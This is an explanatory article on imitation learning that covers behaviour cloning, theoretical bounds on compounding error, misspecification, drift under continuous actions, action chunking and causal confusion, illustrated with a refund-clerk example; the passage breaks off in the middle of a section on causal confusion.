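# Do agents trained to copy humans stay faithful after replacing them?

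## Learning by copying people, and three meanings of faithfulness

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent learns a task from records of someone else doing it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, adds tasks that would be unsafe to learn by trial and error, and counts cars that steer from camera images among the earliest and most influential uses. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, are also trained mostly by imitation.

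An agent trained to copy people may take over their work. Those people created the situations in its training data. Once they are gone, the agent faces situations created by its own earlier actions, other people may treat it differently from a human, and fewer people remain to show it what to do. Whether it then stays faithful to the people it copied depends partly on how it learned and partly on what "faithful" means.

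### Basic terms

Suppose a clerk at an online shop settles refund claims. Each claim takes her 100 steps, such as opening a message, checking the courier's tracking page, asking for a photograph, and approving part of the sum. The shop records what appears on her screen and what she does there, trains software on the recordings, and then replaces her with the software.

The clerk is the *demonstrator*, whose behaviour the agent copies. Many papers say "expert", but the theory does not require her to be good at the work. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, allow the demonstrator to behave in any way. The software is the *imitator*, an agent trained to choose the actions that the demonstrator would choose. A *state* is the situation in which one of them picks an action, including any visible history of the case. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability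 of each action in each state, written π(a | s). If the clerk responds to a certain kind of message by approving the claim nine times in ten and otherwise asking for a photograph, her policy in that state is 0.9 for approval and 0.1 for the request. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) in one claim from start to finish, and the *horizon*, T, is the number of steps in it, here 100.

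The most widely used way to train an imitator from recordings is *behaviour cloning*, which treats the task as ordinary prediction. Santana sets out the procedure. The engineer cuts the trajectories into separate pairs, each holding a state and the action the demonstrator took there, so that 10,000 recorded claims yield a million pairs. A neural network reads a state and puts out a probability for every possible action. Training then adjusts the network to make this average as small as possible over all M pairs:

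−(1/M) Σ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

A pair adds about 0.11 to the sum if the network gave the clerk's actual choice a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave that choice a probability of 0.01. Training therefore adjusts the network most in response to choices to which it gave a low probability.

The average in this formula covers only states that the clerk reached, so it doesn't measure how the network behaves in other states. The formula also treats each pair as independent, which leaves out the effect of one action on the next state. A poor choice at step 12 counts the same whether it spoils the remaining 88 steps or changes nothing. The recordings can also lack information that the clerk had. If she sometimes telephones a customer, the screen does not show the imitator what she heard.

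### Language models as imitators

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) puts this into the terms above. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's distribution π(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁). The product of these probabilities over a text is the probability of the whole text. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of writing, adjusts the model to maximise the logarithm of that product. This is behaviour cloning, with everyone who wrote the text as a demonstrator.

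A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised up to November 2026), Lambert prompts the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about state governors, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same loss as pretraining to selected examples of a request followed by a good answer. This imitation is more deliberate than in pretraining because someone has chosen or written each example for the purpose.

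The demonstrator at this stage can be another model instead of a person. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later assistants, learned from about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe from 2024, used about a million examples, which Lambert describes as primarily synthetic, drawn from other models such as GPT-4o.

Few current agents are pure imitators, since developers usually follow these stages with reinforcement learning. The model produces its own answers or attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from a second model trained on human preferences or from a program, such as the unit tests and exact-match checks listed in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook (Verma, 2026). This stage is becoming a larger part of training. According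 to Lambert, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 model took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model, and he reports rapid growth in the years since.

Imitation still leaves its mark on the result. In the standard recipe for learning from human preferences, training maximises

E[r] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the score, π_ref is the policy at the start of this stage, D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new policy has moved from it, and β sets the price of moving. With a very large β the agent remains the imitator it was. With β at zero only the score counts. Reinforcement learning does close one gap that behaviour cloning leaves open, because the model practises on text that it has produced itself. But it also gives the agent something to pursue other than resemblance to people. Findings about pure imitators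 therefore apply to today's agents in part: they describe the policy from which reinforcement learning starts, and whatever of that policy survives it.

### Faithful in action, in outcome or in purpose

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, observe that some tasks require the demonstrator's exact trajectory, while others allow a different path to a similar result. They also separate learning *how* a demonstrator acts from learning *why*. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, similarly distinguish between picking the demonstrator's actions, pursuing the demonstrator's goals, and matching some of the outcomes. These distinctions suggest three meanings of faithfulness.

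An imitator is *faithful in action* if it chooses the same actions as the demonstrator in the same states. If the demonstrator varies her choices, the imitator must make them with the same probabilities, which is a stricter demand than guessing her choice as often as possible. A toy example from Cohen and colleagues shows the difference. A travel agent recommends restaurants to clients, and a client leaves once the recommendations are 100 times more likely under some other pattern of tastes than under the client's own. Suppose a client wants a Michelin-starred restaurant on two nights in three. An assistant that recommends a starred restaurant every night will agree with the travel agent's pick on two thirds of nights, whereas one that copies her frequencies will agree on only five ninths. Yet the first assistant loses the client within twelve recommendations, because twelve starred restaurants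 in a row are about 130 times more likely for a client who always wants one.

An imitator is *faithful in outcome* if events unfold much as they would have with the demonstrator in charge. Cohen and colleagues think this is probably what people want from an imitator, and they formalize it by comparing an event's probability when the imitator acts with its probability if the demonstrator had acted the whole time. An imitator is *faithful in purpose* if it serves the same aims as the demonstrator, whatever actions it takes.

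The link between action and outcome is a matter of arithmetic. The probability of a whole trajectory is

P(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

where the π terms belong to whoever is acting and the P terms belong to the world. If the imitator's π equals the clerk's in every state that can arise, and the world responds as it did before, then every trajectory keeps its old probability. Perfect faithfulness in action brings faithfulness in outcome with it, but only on those two conditions.

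The world's response can change even when the imitator matches the clerk's policy in every state. The clerk approves claims under £20 without asking for a photograph, and the imitator does the same. Unlike her, it replies within a second at any hour, so a customer can try a dozen amounts in an evening, find the limit and post it on a forum. Claims for £19 then multiply, and the shop pays out far more than it did under the clerk.

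Actions can also differ while the aim stays the same. Suppose the courier's tracking page is down. The clerk would have telephoned the depot, but the imitator cannot telephone, so it asks the customer for the card that the driver left. Its actions differ from hers, and perhaps its results do too, since some customers will have thrown the card away, but it has the same aim of learning whether the parcel arrived. Behaviour cloning gives the imitator no credit for pursuing the same aim. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers the score that the demonstrator seems to be maximising, then trains an agent to maximise it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis consider this especially useful where direct copying may fail because the environment or the task has changed. However, it relies on inferring aims that nobody recorded.

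The clerk also has a bad habit of refusing claims with long attachments without opening them when she gets tired towards the end of a shift. She would not defend this if asked. An imitator that does the same at the same hour is faithful in action and in outcome, but it fails the purpose that she and her employer share. Santana notes that people steering robots or simulated characters overshoot turns, hesitate and move jerkily, and that even perfect imitation reproduces these flaws. Foster and colleagues, like much of the theory, judge an imitator by its *regret*, the demonstrator's expected total score minus the imitator's. A perfect copy of the tired clerk has zero regret, so this measure cannot reveal her bad habit. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis report that some methods reduce the demonstrator's influence where her data look unreliable. Someone then has to decide which of her choices were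 mistakes.

Employers mostly care about faithfulness in purpose, and about outcomes as evidence of it. Behaviour cloning directly trains only faithfulness in action, in the states the demonstrator visited, and any other faithfulness has to follow from that.

### What replacement changes

While the clerk does the job and the software only predicts her next move, a wrong prediction has no effect on the case. The case follows her actions, so the next state is still one that she produced. Handing the job to the software changes this in three ways.

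The imitator's inputs now result from its own actions. By step 40 of a claim, the messages on the screen are replies to 39 earlier choices made by the imitator instead of the clerk. Suppose the imitator asks for the same photograph twice, which the clerk hardly ever did, and the customer answers angrily. The recordings contain few angry customers at that stage of a claim, so the imitator has few examples to guide its reply when tact matters most. This difference between the states in the training data and the states the imitator meets when it acts is called *covariate shift*. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, ranks it among the main obstacles to trustworthy use of cloned policies. *Physical AI* describes a robot whose slightly misaligned grasp leads to a view it has never seen, and warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the robot acts for itself. Language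 models face the same shift. In pretraining, the text before each prediction comes from the training data, but in use, a growing part of it is the model's own. How fast such errors build up over 100 steps can be analyzed mathematically, and the answer depends on the task.

Each new refund claim starts afresh, which helps, but the customer remembers earlier ones. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative who deals with clients by email, where nobody can reset a relationship that has gone wrong. A customer whom the imitator offended in March comes back in June with a different tone, so the damage carries over from one 100-step case to the next.

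Other people also adjust to the replacement. The recordings show how customers behaved towards a human clerk who might remember them, take pity on them or grow suspicious. Customers may be more patient with software, ruder to it or more willing to lie to it. A warehouse manager who used to ring the clerk about a faulty batch may not think to tell a program. These changes alter the P terms in the trajectory formula, so even an exact copy of the clerk's policy does not prevent them.

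Finally, people stop producing demonstrations and corrections. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say an obvious benefit of imitation is that no human needs to be available at decision time. But later, when the shop starts selling a new kind of product, no clerk is settling claims about it, so there is nothing new to record. And when the imitator handles an angry customer badly, nobody nearby has the practice to show a better reply.

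Meta has tried something close to the refund shop's plan. In April 2026 it set out to record the mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes of its employees in the United States, with occasional snapshots of their screens. A spokesperson said in LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers' clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) that models for everyday computer tasks "need real examples of how people actually use them". According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, looked forward in an internal memo to agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review. Under that plan, reviewers would still be there to correct the agents after the people who did the work by hand had moved on. It is less clear how good their corrections would be once they no longer did the work themselves.

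The recordings stopped sooner than that, and for a different reason. Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, reported in June that the company had halted the collection after exposing sensitive data to its whole staff. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the programme in September as suspended after the leak and worker protests.

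## How small copying errors grow over a long task

Suppose the refund clerk's imitator makes one mistake in every 1,000 steps when engineers test it on her recordings. A claim takes 100 steps, so roughly one claim in ten contains a mistake. A mistake spoils only one step if the imitator returns to the clerk's path at the next step, but a mistake at step 3 spoils 98 steps if it never returns. Engineers can't tell from the test score which will happen. *Compounding error* is the growth of total error when one mistake leads to states in which further mistakes are more likely. Researchers who study it have worked out much of what determines whether an imitator recovers.

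### The classical bound

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the standard result in 2010. It links a number that engineers can measure to a number that they care about. The measurable one, ε, is the share of steps on which the imitator's action differs from the demonstrator's, in states that the demonstrator reached. Engineers estimate it by keeping some recordings out of training and testing the imitator on them. What they care about is the extra cost of letting the imitator act. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and the extra cost is the imitator's expected total over a task minus the demonstrator's. The bound is

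extra cost ≤ T²ε

The proof is short if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state. Write εₜ for the chance of a slip at step t in the demonstrator's states, so that the average of the εₜ is ε. Until its first slip, the imitator follows the demonstrator's path exactly, so the chance that the first slip comes at step t is at most εₜ. After that the proof assumes the worst, namely that each of the T − t + 1 steps from the slip onwards costs 1 more than it would have under the demonstrator. Adding up gives

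extra cost ≤ Σ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ εₜ = T × Tε = T²ε

One factor of T counts the opportunities to slip, and the other counts the steps that a slip can spoil.

For the clerk's imitator, T = 100 and ε = 0.001, so the bound is 10 wrong steps per claim. An exact calculation for a simple case gives about half of that. Suppose a slip is equally likely at every step and every step after a slip is also wrong. Step t is then right only if none of the first t steps contains a slip, which has probability 0.999ᵗ. Summing 1 − 0.999ᵗ over 100 steps gives an average of 4.9 wrong steps per claim. If the imitator corrects each slip immediately, the average is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Doubling the length of a claim to 200 steps nearly quadruples the first figure, to 18.8, and doubles the second, to 0.2.

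The bound is as high as 10 because it has to cover errors that cluster at the start. An imitator that gets the first step wrong in one claim out of ten, and never errs otherwise in the clerk's states, also has ε = 0.001. If it can't recover from that error, it loses an average of 0.1 × 100 = 10 steps per claim. Foster and colleagues report that Ross and Bagnell found tasks with only three states in which losses grow this fast, so no proof could lower the bound for every task.

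A task is *recoverable* if one wrong action does little harm when the demonstrator acts from then on. This depends on the clerk's ability to repair a mistake, which the imitator may lack. She could calm a customer annoyed by a repeated request, perhaps in two messages, but the recordings contain few examples of this. An imitator trained on them may make the situation worse, even in a task where she could easily recover. People can supply the missing examples by correcting the imitator in the states it reaches, which reduces the bound to the order of Tε in recoverable tasks.

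Like regret, the extra cost is measured relative to the clerk's own conduct, so an imitator adds nothing to it by copying her bad habits. The cost may be the shop's losses or the number of steps on which the imitator's choice differs from the clerk's. A cost of 1 stands for the worst that can happen in a single step, so if that is a wrongful payment of £5,000, an extra cost of 10 is £50,000 per claim. The bounds therefore concern faithfulness in action and outcome, but don't measure faithfulness in purpose.

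### How the quadratic growth can disappear

Foster and colleagues showed that, under three conditions, the performance gap between a demonstrator and an imitator trained only on recordings grows in proportion to T. For more than a decade, theorists had assumed that it grew in proportion to T². The first condition is that the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. The second is that the task is *realisable*, meaning the imitator's model class can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. The third is that the imitator uses one policy throughout the task instead of learning a separate one for each step.

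The argument measures error over whole trajectories instead of single steps. Let ρ be the probability that the imitator and the demonstrator disagree at least once in a trajectory of T steps. With probability 1 − ρ the imitator does everything the demonstrator would have done, so its expected loss exceeds the demonstrator's by at most Tρ. The value of ρ is the same on the demonstrator's trajectories as on the imitator's, because the two coincide until the first disagreement. The bound therefore carries over from the states in the training data to the states the imitator meets, with no added penalty for covariate shift.

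So far nothing is gained, since ρ could be as large as Tε, and that gives T²ε again. The gain comes from how fast training reduces ρ. Behaviour cloning with the log loss adds up −ln π(a | s) over every step of every recording. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and the product of these terms over a trajectory is the imitator's share of that trajectory's probability. Training on the log loss therefore selects the policy under which the recorded trajectories, taken whole, are most probable. Standard statistical theory then limits the distance between the imitator's distribution over trajectories and the demonstrator's. Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that do not overlap. They prove that ρ is at most four times this distance, and the final result is

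extra cost ≤ 8T × ln(2N/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded trajectories, N is the number of candidate policies in the model class, and δ is the probability that the bound fails because of an unlucky sample.

Suppose the class contains a million candidates, the shop has 10,000 recorded claims, and δ is 0.05. The bound is then 1.4 steps for a 100-step claim and 2.8 steps for a 200-step claim. Real neural networks have infinitely many possible settings, but similar formulas apply with a different measure of complexity in place of ln N.

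The single-policy condition matters because learning a separate rule for each step would make ln N grow in proportion to T, and the quadratic growth would return. Over 100 steps, the imitator would have 100 rules to learn from the same recordings. Foster and colleagues note that virtually all practical imitators, including the transformers behind language models, share their parameters across steps.

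The choice of loss also matters. If the loss just counts wrong actions, the same guarantee holds only when the trained policy fits every recording perfectly. Under that loss, a small training error can become T times larger once the imitator acts, but under the log loss it stays small.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction in Walker2d, where a simulated figure has to walk to the right without falling, and in Beamrider, an Atari game where the player shoots enemies. The demonstrators were trained networks. The researchers varied the task length from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the scores so that the demonstrator earned about 1 at every length. With this scaling, the theory predicts that regret won't change with length. The imitator's regret hardly changed in Walker2d and fell slightly in Beamrider, perhaps because longer recordings hold more examples.

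By contrast, a small transformer that had to close nested brackets in the right order did worse on longer sequences, and a simulated car that had to dodge obstacles did slightly worse on longer roads. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task, since a longer bracket sequence requires a more complex policy. To check this, they measured the size of the weights in the demonstrators' networks, a rough indicator of complexity. The weights grew much larger with length for the brackets but only slightly larger for the car.

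In all four tasks, the experimenters ensured that the task was realisable by giving the imitator the same network design as its demonstrator. The results support the theory where its conditions hold, but they do not show how often real tasks meet those conditions. Foster and colleagues expect cloned policies to become unstable in practice.

A human clerk breaks one of the conditions because she varies her choices. For demonstrators who choose at random between actions, the bound becomes roughly T × √(ln N / n). To keep this bound constant as tasks get longer, the number of recordings must grow with T². Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in the worst case. The number needed grows only in proportion to T if no single choice changes the expected total by more than a fixed amount. So if the clerk approves nine in ten claims of some kind and asks for a photograph for the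 others, the shop needs to know how much that choice affects the rest of the claim.

### When the model cannot match the demonstrator

Realisability is the condition most likely to fail for a copy of a person. When it fails, no policy in the model class equals the demonstrator's, which is called *misspecification*. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) lists some ways this happens. The imitator may lack information that the demonstrator used, such as what the clerk learned by telephoning a customer. A model may be too small to represent all the text on the internet, or developers may train a weak model to copy a strong one.

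At best, training can then find the closest policy in the class. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, minimizing the log loss can return a policy whose distance from the demonstrator is larger than the closest policy's by a factor that grows with the task length T. If the closest policy has a squared Hellinger distance of 0.001 from the demonstrator, training on tasks of 100 steps can return one whose distance is on the order of 0.1. The error can be even larger if some policies in the class give zero probability to an action that the demonstrator took. Such a policy has infinite log loss, so training rejects it however good it is elsewhere.

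Rohatgi and colleagues show that any method that sums a loss over single steps must, on some tasks, lose a factor of order T, whichever loss it uses. A method from statistics called the ρ-estimator loses only a constant factor, so the recordings contain enough information to do better. However, it has to find a policy that compares well with every other policy in the class, which takes too much computation to be practical.

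*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the cause with a small example. Each case consists of T = 100 yes-or-no choices. In 99 cases out of 100, the demonstrator makes each choice as if by tossing a fair coin. In the remaining case, the demonstrator says yes every time. The imitator can tell the two kinds of case apart, but it has only one adjustable number, θ, for both. At θ = 0, it says yes half the time in every case, which exactly matches the demonstrator in the common cases. At θ = 1, the highest value allowed, it says yes 73 per cent of the time in the rare case and 52.5 per cent of the time in the common ones.

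Training sets θ to 1. The rare case makes up one hundredth of the data, but the imitator does badly on all 100 of its steps. Moving θ from 0 to 1 lowers the average loss by 0.38 through the rare case and raises it by 0.12 through the common ones. The resulting policy is biased in 99 per cent of its work, although a policy without that bias was available. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

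No choice in this example affects a later one, so the imitator never meets an unfamiliar state and covariate shift does not contribute to the error. The error grows because training adds up losses over long sequences with a model that cannot fit them all. In the classical argument, error grows because of what happens after a mistake.

Jiang and colleagues also establish how much of this growth is avoidable for simple models that choose between two actions using a weighted sum of fixed features. They give an efficient training method under which error grows by a factor of order √T instead of T, or about 10 instead of 100 when T = 100. The method gives less weight to the few trajectories that fit badly and would otherwise dominate. They then prove that no efficient method can do better in general if it must return a policy from this class of models, under the standard assumption that the hardest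 problems in NP have no fast solution. It is not known whether the same holds for neural networks.

Another 2026 paper, Xu, Yuan and Zhan's *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argues that the factor of T is an artefact of the Hellinger distance. It instead measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between distributions over whole trajectories, which is what the log loss minimises. This divergence is an exact sum over steps, and under it the trained policy's error is within a factor close to 1 of the best policy's at any length. The part of the error that comes from limited data still has a factor of T, but more recordings reduce it.

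The two sides agree about which policy training returns but disagree about how to measure its error. In the coin example, even the best policy has a divergence of at least 0.31, because the divergence counts every step of the rare case. By that measure, training has not missed a good policy, because none exists. By the Hellinger distance, θ = 0 does well because it is exactly right in 99 cases out of 100. A shop that wants most of its claims to go as they did under the clerk should prefer the Hellinger distance, and by that measure the damage is real and more recordings do not remove it.

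### Continuous actions

An imitator can match the clerk exactly because she chooses from a finite list of actions, but a robot chooses numbers, such as the torque on a joint. If the demonstrator applies 5.00 units and the imitator applies 4.98, that counts as a mismatch, and there will be one like it at practically every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that as the number of examples n grows, the size of such an error can shrink like 1/n while the chance of an exact match stays at zero. The classical bound then has ε = 1 and is useless. The log-loss argument also fails because it too relies on exact matches.

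With continuous actions, the important question is whether a small error shrinks or grows in the steps that follow. One would expect it to shrink in a *stable* system, where the effect of any push fades by a constant factor at each step, as a pendulum in oil comes to rest. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this isn't enough. They construct a family of tasks in which the system is stable when left alone and also stable under the demonstrator's control. The demonstrator is smooth and deterministic, and an imitator can learn to copy it with a small error ε in the demonstrator's states. Yet on some task in the family, the error once the imitator acts is at least a constant times

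1.05ᵀ × ε

until it reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps the factor is about 130. At this rate, an engineer who halves the training error gains only about 14 more steps before the damage reaches the same level.

The theorem covers every method that learns from recordings alone, including inverse reinforcement learning without further practice. It applies only if the policy that the method returns is a smooth function of the current state, apart from random noise whose distribution is the same in every state. A second theorem removes this restriction for systems that are unstable when left alone. The factor is then 2ᵀ for any policy, provided the state has enough dimensions, so an error of 0.001 can reach full size in about ten steps.

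To correct a drift while reversing, a driver with a trailer has to turn the wheel the opposite way from a driver without one. But if both drivers are recorded reversing in a perfectly straight line, the wheel stays still in both sets of recordings, and nobody can learn from them which way to turn it. An imitator that drifts a little to the left has to guess. If it guesses wrong, its correction adds to the drift, and the next correction is larger.

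Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple mathematical version. Let x be the drift and u the imitator's correction, and suppose that

next x = ±1.1x + u

where the sign is the same throughout but unknown. An imitator with a smooth policy responds to small drifts with roughly u = kx for some number k. If the sign is plus, each step multiplies the drift by k + 1.1. If it is minus, each step multiplies it by k − 1.1. These two factors are 2.2 apart, so at least one of them has a size of 1.1 or more, and the drift grows exponentially in that system. Choosing k = −1.1 removes the drift at once if the sign is plus. If the sign is minus, it more than doubles the drift at each step, and a drift of 0.001 exceeds 1 after nine steps.

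This toy system is unstable when left alone. The main proof requires two systems that are stable when left alone, so it uses two dimensions. The demonstrators' later states all lie along one direction, where the two systems behave alike and so do the two demonstrators. Doing nothing would be safe in either system, but it would copy the demonstrators badly, since they do act. Copying them along the recorded direction cancels an interaction between the two directions that had kept one of the systems stable. That system then needs a correction along the unrecorded direction, but the same correction makes the drift grow in the other system.

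Simchowitz and colleagues simulated the hard system and trained several imitators on it. With ordinary behaviour cloning, the loss on held-out demonstrations fell during training, but the imitator performed increasingly badly when it was allowed to act. An engineer who watched only the loss would have thought the imitator was improving. Random actions did better than every trained policy, because they do not respond to the state and their effects die out in a stable system.

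These theorems describe the worst task in a family, and errors grow less on many other tasks. Walker2d also has continuous actions, but the regret of the imitators that Foster and colleagues trained on it did not grow between 50 and 500 steps.

### Ways round exponential growth

The restriction on policies suggests that an imitator could avoid this drift by using more than the current state. In the toy system, it could use a clock to alternate between u = −1.1x and u = +1.1x. One of the two is right for either sign, so the drift would be gone within two steps of correction. It could also use a memory of how the system responded to its last action to work out the sign.

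Robot engineers already use a technique related to these tricks, called *action chunking*, in which the imitator reads the state, plans several actions, and carries them all out before reading the state again. On the hard system, Simchowitz and colleagues compared ordinary behaviour cloning with Diffusion Policy, a method that produces actions by refining random noise in stages. Diffusion Policy did better, and better still when it carried out chunks of four or eight actions.

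Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain why chunking helps in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. Errors grow exponentially because the imitator keeps responding badly to its own drift. During a chunk it does not respond to anything, so a stable system has time to shrink the drift. They prove that if the system is stable when left alone and the chunks are long enough, the total squared error is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. The chunks can be quite short, since the necessary length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system.

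In one test, an imitator learned to hang up a tool with a simulated robot arm from 100 demonstrations by a trained policy. Carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions before reading the state again raised the success rate sharply. Training the imitator to predict long sequences mattered much less if it still read the state after each action. Chunking depends on a stable environment, though. The arm was stable because a low-level controller moved it to whatever position the policy requested. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has no such controller, and chunking ruined performance there.

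The other way to avoid exponential growth in errors is to change the recordings. If the driver in the comparison had drifted a little and corrected it, the recordings would have shown which way to turn the wheel. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when the demonstrator's states are spread out enough in every direction, plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth, and the factor rises only in proportion to T. Their proof requires the demonstrator to keep the system stable, but the system need not be stable on its own.

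Few skilled demonstrators drift on their own, so Zhang and colleagues add the drift artificially. While the demonstrator works, a program disturbs each action slightly before the robot carries it out. The recording keeps the demonstrator's intended action, so the imitator learns the corrections and not the disturbances. About half of the recordings should stay undisturbed, because otherwise the imitator would learn how to behave near the normal path but not quite on it. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with this mixture, the total error grows at most in proportion to T if the system and the policies are smooth.

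In HalfCheetah and in Humanoid, a simulated human body, adding noise to the demonstrator's actions while recording the intended ones worked as well as methods that return to the demonstrator repeatedly, even though it collected all its data in one round. Larger noise worked better, up to a limit. In HalfCheetah, recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones performed very badly when the noise was large. Zhang and colleagues caution that adding noise may not suit robots that do very delicate work.

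The refund shop could do the equivalent by sending a needless second request for a photograph in some of the clerk's claims and recording how she corrects the mistake. Some customers would have a worse experience as a result. The shop would also have to do this before it replaces her.

### When fixed recordings are enough

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) had earlier sorted tasks into three regimes, based on whether the model class can represent the demonstrator and whether the demonstrator visited the states that the imitator will reach. They express the second condition as a number C, the largest ratio, across all states, of how often the imitator visits a state to how often the demonstrator did. If angry customers make up one in 1,000 of the clerk's states and one in 100 of the imitator's, the ratio is 10. If the clerk never met an angry customer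 but the imitator does, the ratio is infinite.

| Regime | Can the model represent the demonstrator? | Did the demonstrator visit the imitator's states? | Extra cost of behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Falls to zero with enough data |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, with a ratio of at most C | At most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller |
| Hard | No | Not all of them | Up to T²ε |

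In the table, u is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator acts from then on, so it is small in tasks where the demonstrator can easily recover. The chance of a wrong action is ε in the demonstrator's states and at most C times as high in the imitator's. Each wrong action adds a loss of at most u, so the expected loss over T steps is at most TCuε. If C is 10 and the clerk could repair any slip with a loss of two steps, the bound for her imitator is 100 × 10 × 2 × 0.001 = 2, compared with 10 from the classical formula.

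Spencer and colleagues suspect that the middle regime is common in practice, and they propose a family of methods for it called ALICE. Engineers run the imitator in a simulator, see which states it tends to reach, and give recorded examples of those states more weight in training. Under suitable assumptions, this reduces the bound to the order of Tε without further help from the demonstrator. The methods need an accurate simulator, however. Engineers can simulate a drone in a forest fairly well, but it is much harder to simulate how real customers would react to software.

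Experiments by Spencer and colleagues also cast doubt on a good deal of other evidence. They ran plain behaviour cloning on seven standard control tasks with 25 demonstrations each. In Walker2d the demonstrator scored 5,496 and the imitator 5,349. In HalfCheetah the imitator scored slightly higher than the demonstrator, 4,605 to 4,487. The gap was wide only in Ant, a four-legged walker, where the demonstrator scored 4,186 and the imitator 3,353, and scores there varied a lot from run to run. Spencer and colleagues concluded that the usual benchmarks belong to the easy regime and cannot reproduce the failures that engineers see in self-driving cars, where an imitator that brakes by mistake may keep braking. The flat curve that Foster and colleagues later found in Walker2d comes from one of these easy benchmarks.

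The work on continuous actions changes one part of this classification. Spencer and colleagues assumed unlimited data, so a realisable task has ε = 0. The demonstrators in the hard systems of Simchowitz and colleagues are realisable, but with a finite number of recordings ε stays slightly above zero, and in those systems a slight error is enough to make the imitator drift. The demonstrators never visit the states it drifts into, so C is infinite. For robots and vehicles, then, a sufficiently flexible model is not enough to put a task in the easy regime, because the recordings must also cover states near the demonstrator's path.

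Engineers cannot place a task on this map from recordings alone. They can estimate ε from held-out recordings, but C depends on which states the imitator reaches, and u depends on how well the demonstrator copes in them. The recordings may include few or none of those states. To estimate C, engineers have to let the imitator act, in a simulator or on real claims, and compare the states it reaches with those the clerk reaches. To estimate u, they also need the clerk to take over from some of the imitator's states.

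## Copying an action for the wrong reason

An imitator can predict almost all of the clerk's recorded actions from a clue that disappears when she leaves. Suppose she decides to approve a claim, adds an "approved" tag to it, and then makes six clicks that pay the customer. An imitator that pays whenever it sees the tag predicts all six clicks without reading the claim. It misses only the click that adds the tag, which is one error in 100 steps. Once it replaces her, nobody adds the tag, so it never pays anyone. If it did tag a dishonest claim by mistake, it would pay that claim.

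*Causal confusion* means relying on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action in the data but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imitators that learn to drive from camera images. The first sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The second sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training loss, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, but the light stays off until it brakes.

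### Why more information can make an imitator worse

Testing on held-out recordings doesn't expose this mistake. The demonstrator produced those recordings too, so the light and the braking still go together in them. Extra input can therefore lower the agent's error on recordings but make it behave worse once it replaces the demonstrator.

In causal notation, P(brake | light on) is the probability that the driver is braking when someone observes the light on, and it is close to 1. P(brake | do(light on)) is the probability that she brakes when someone has switched the light on, whatever she was doing. Switching on the light would not change her driving, so this is her usual rate of braking. An imitator's own actions switch the light on and off, so it needs the second probability, but only the first can be estimated directly from the recordings. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions,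 that if an imitator responds to every such intervention as the demonstrator would, it must have identified the true causes of her actions.

They tested the effect in MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and in the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrators were networks trained by reinforcement learning. Two imitators with the same network design learned from the same demonstrations. One also saw the demonstrator's previous action, as an extra number in the state or a digit printed on the game screen. The other saw random noise in place of the number, or the unaltered game screen. Both had almost no error on held-out recordings.

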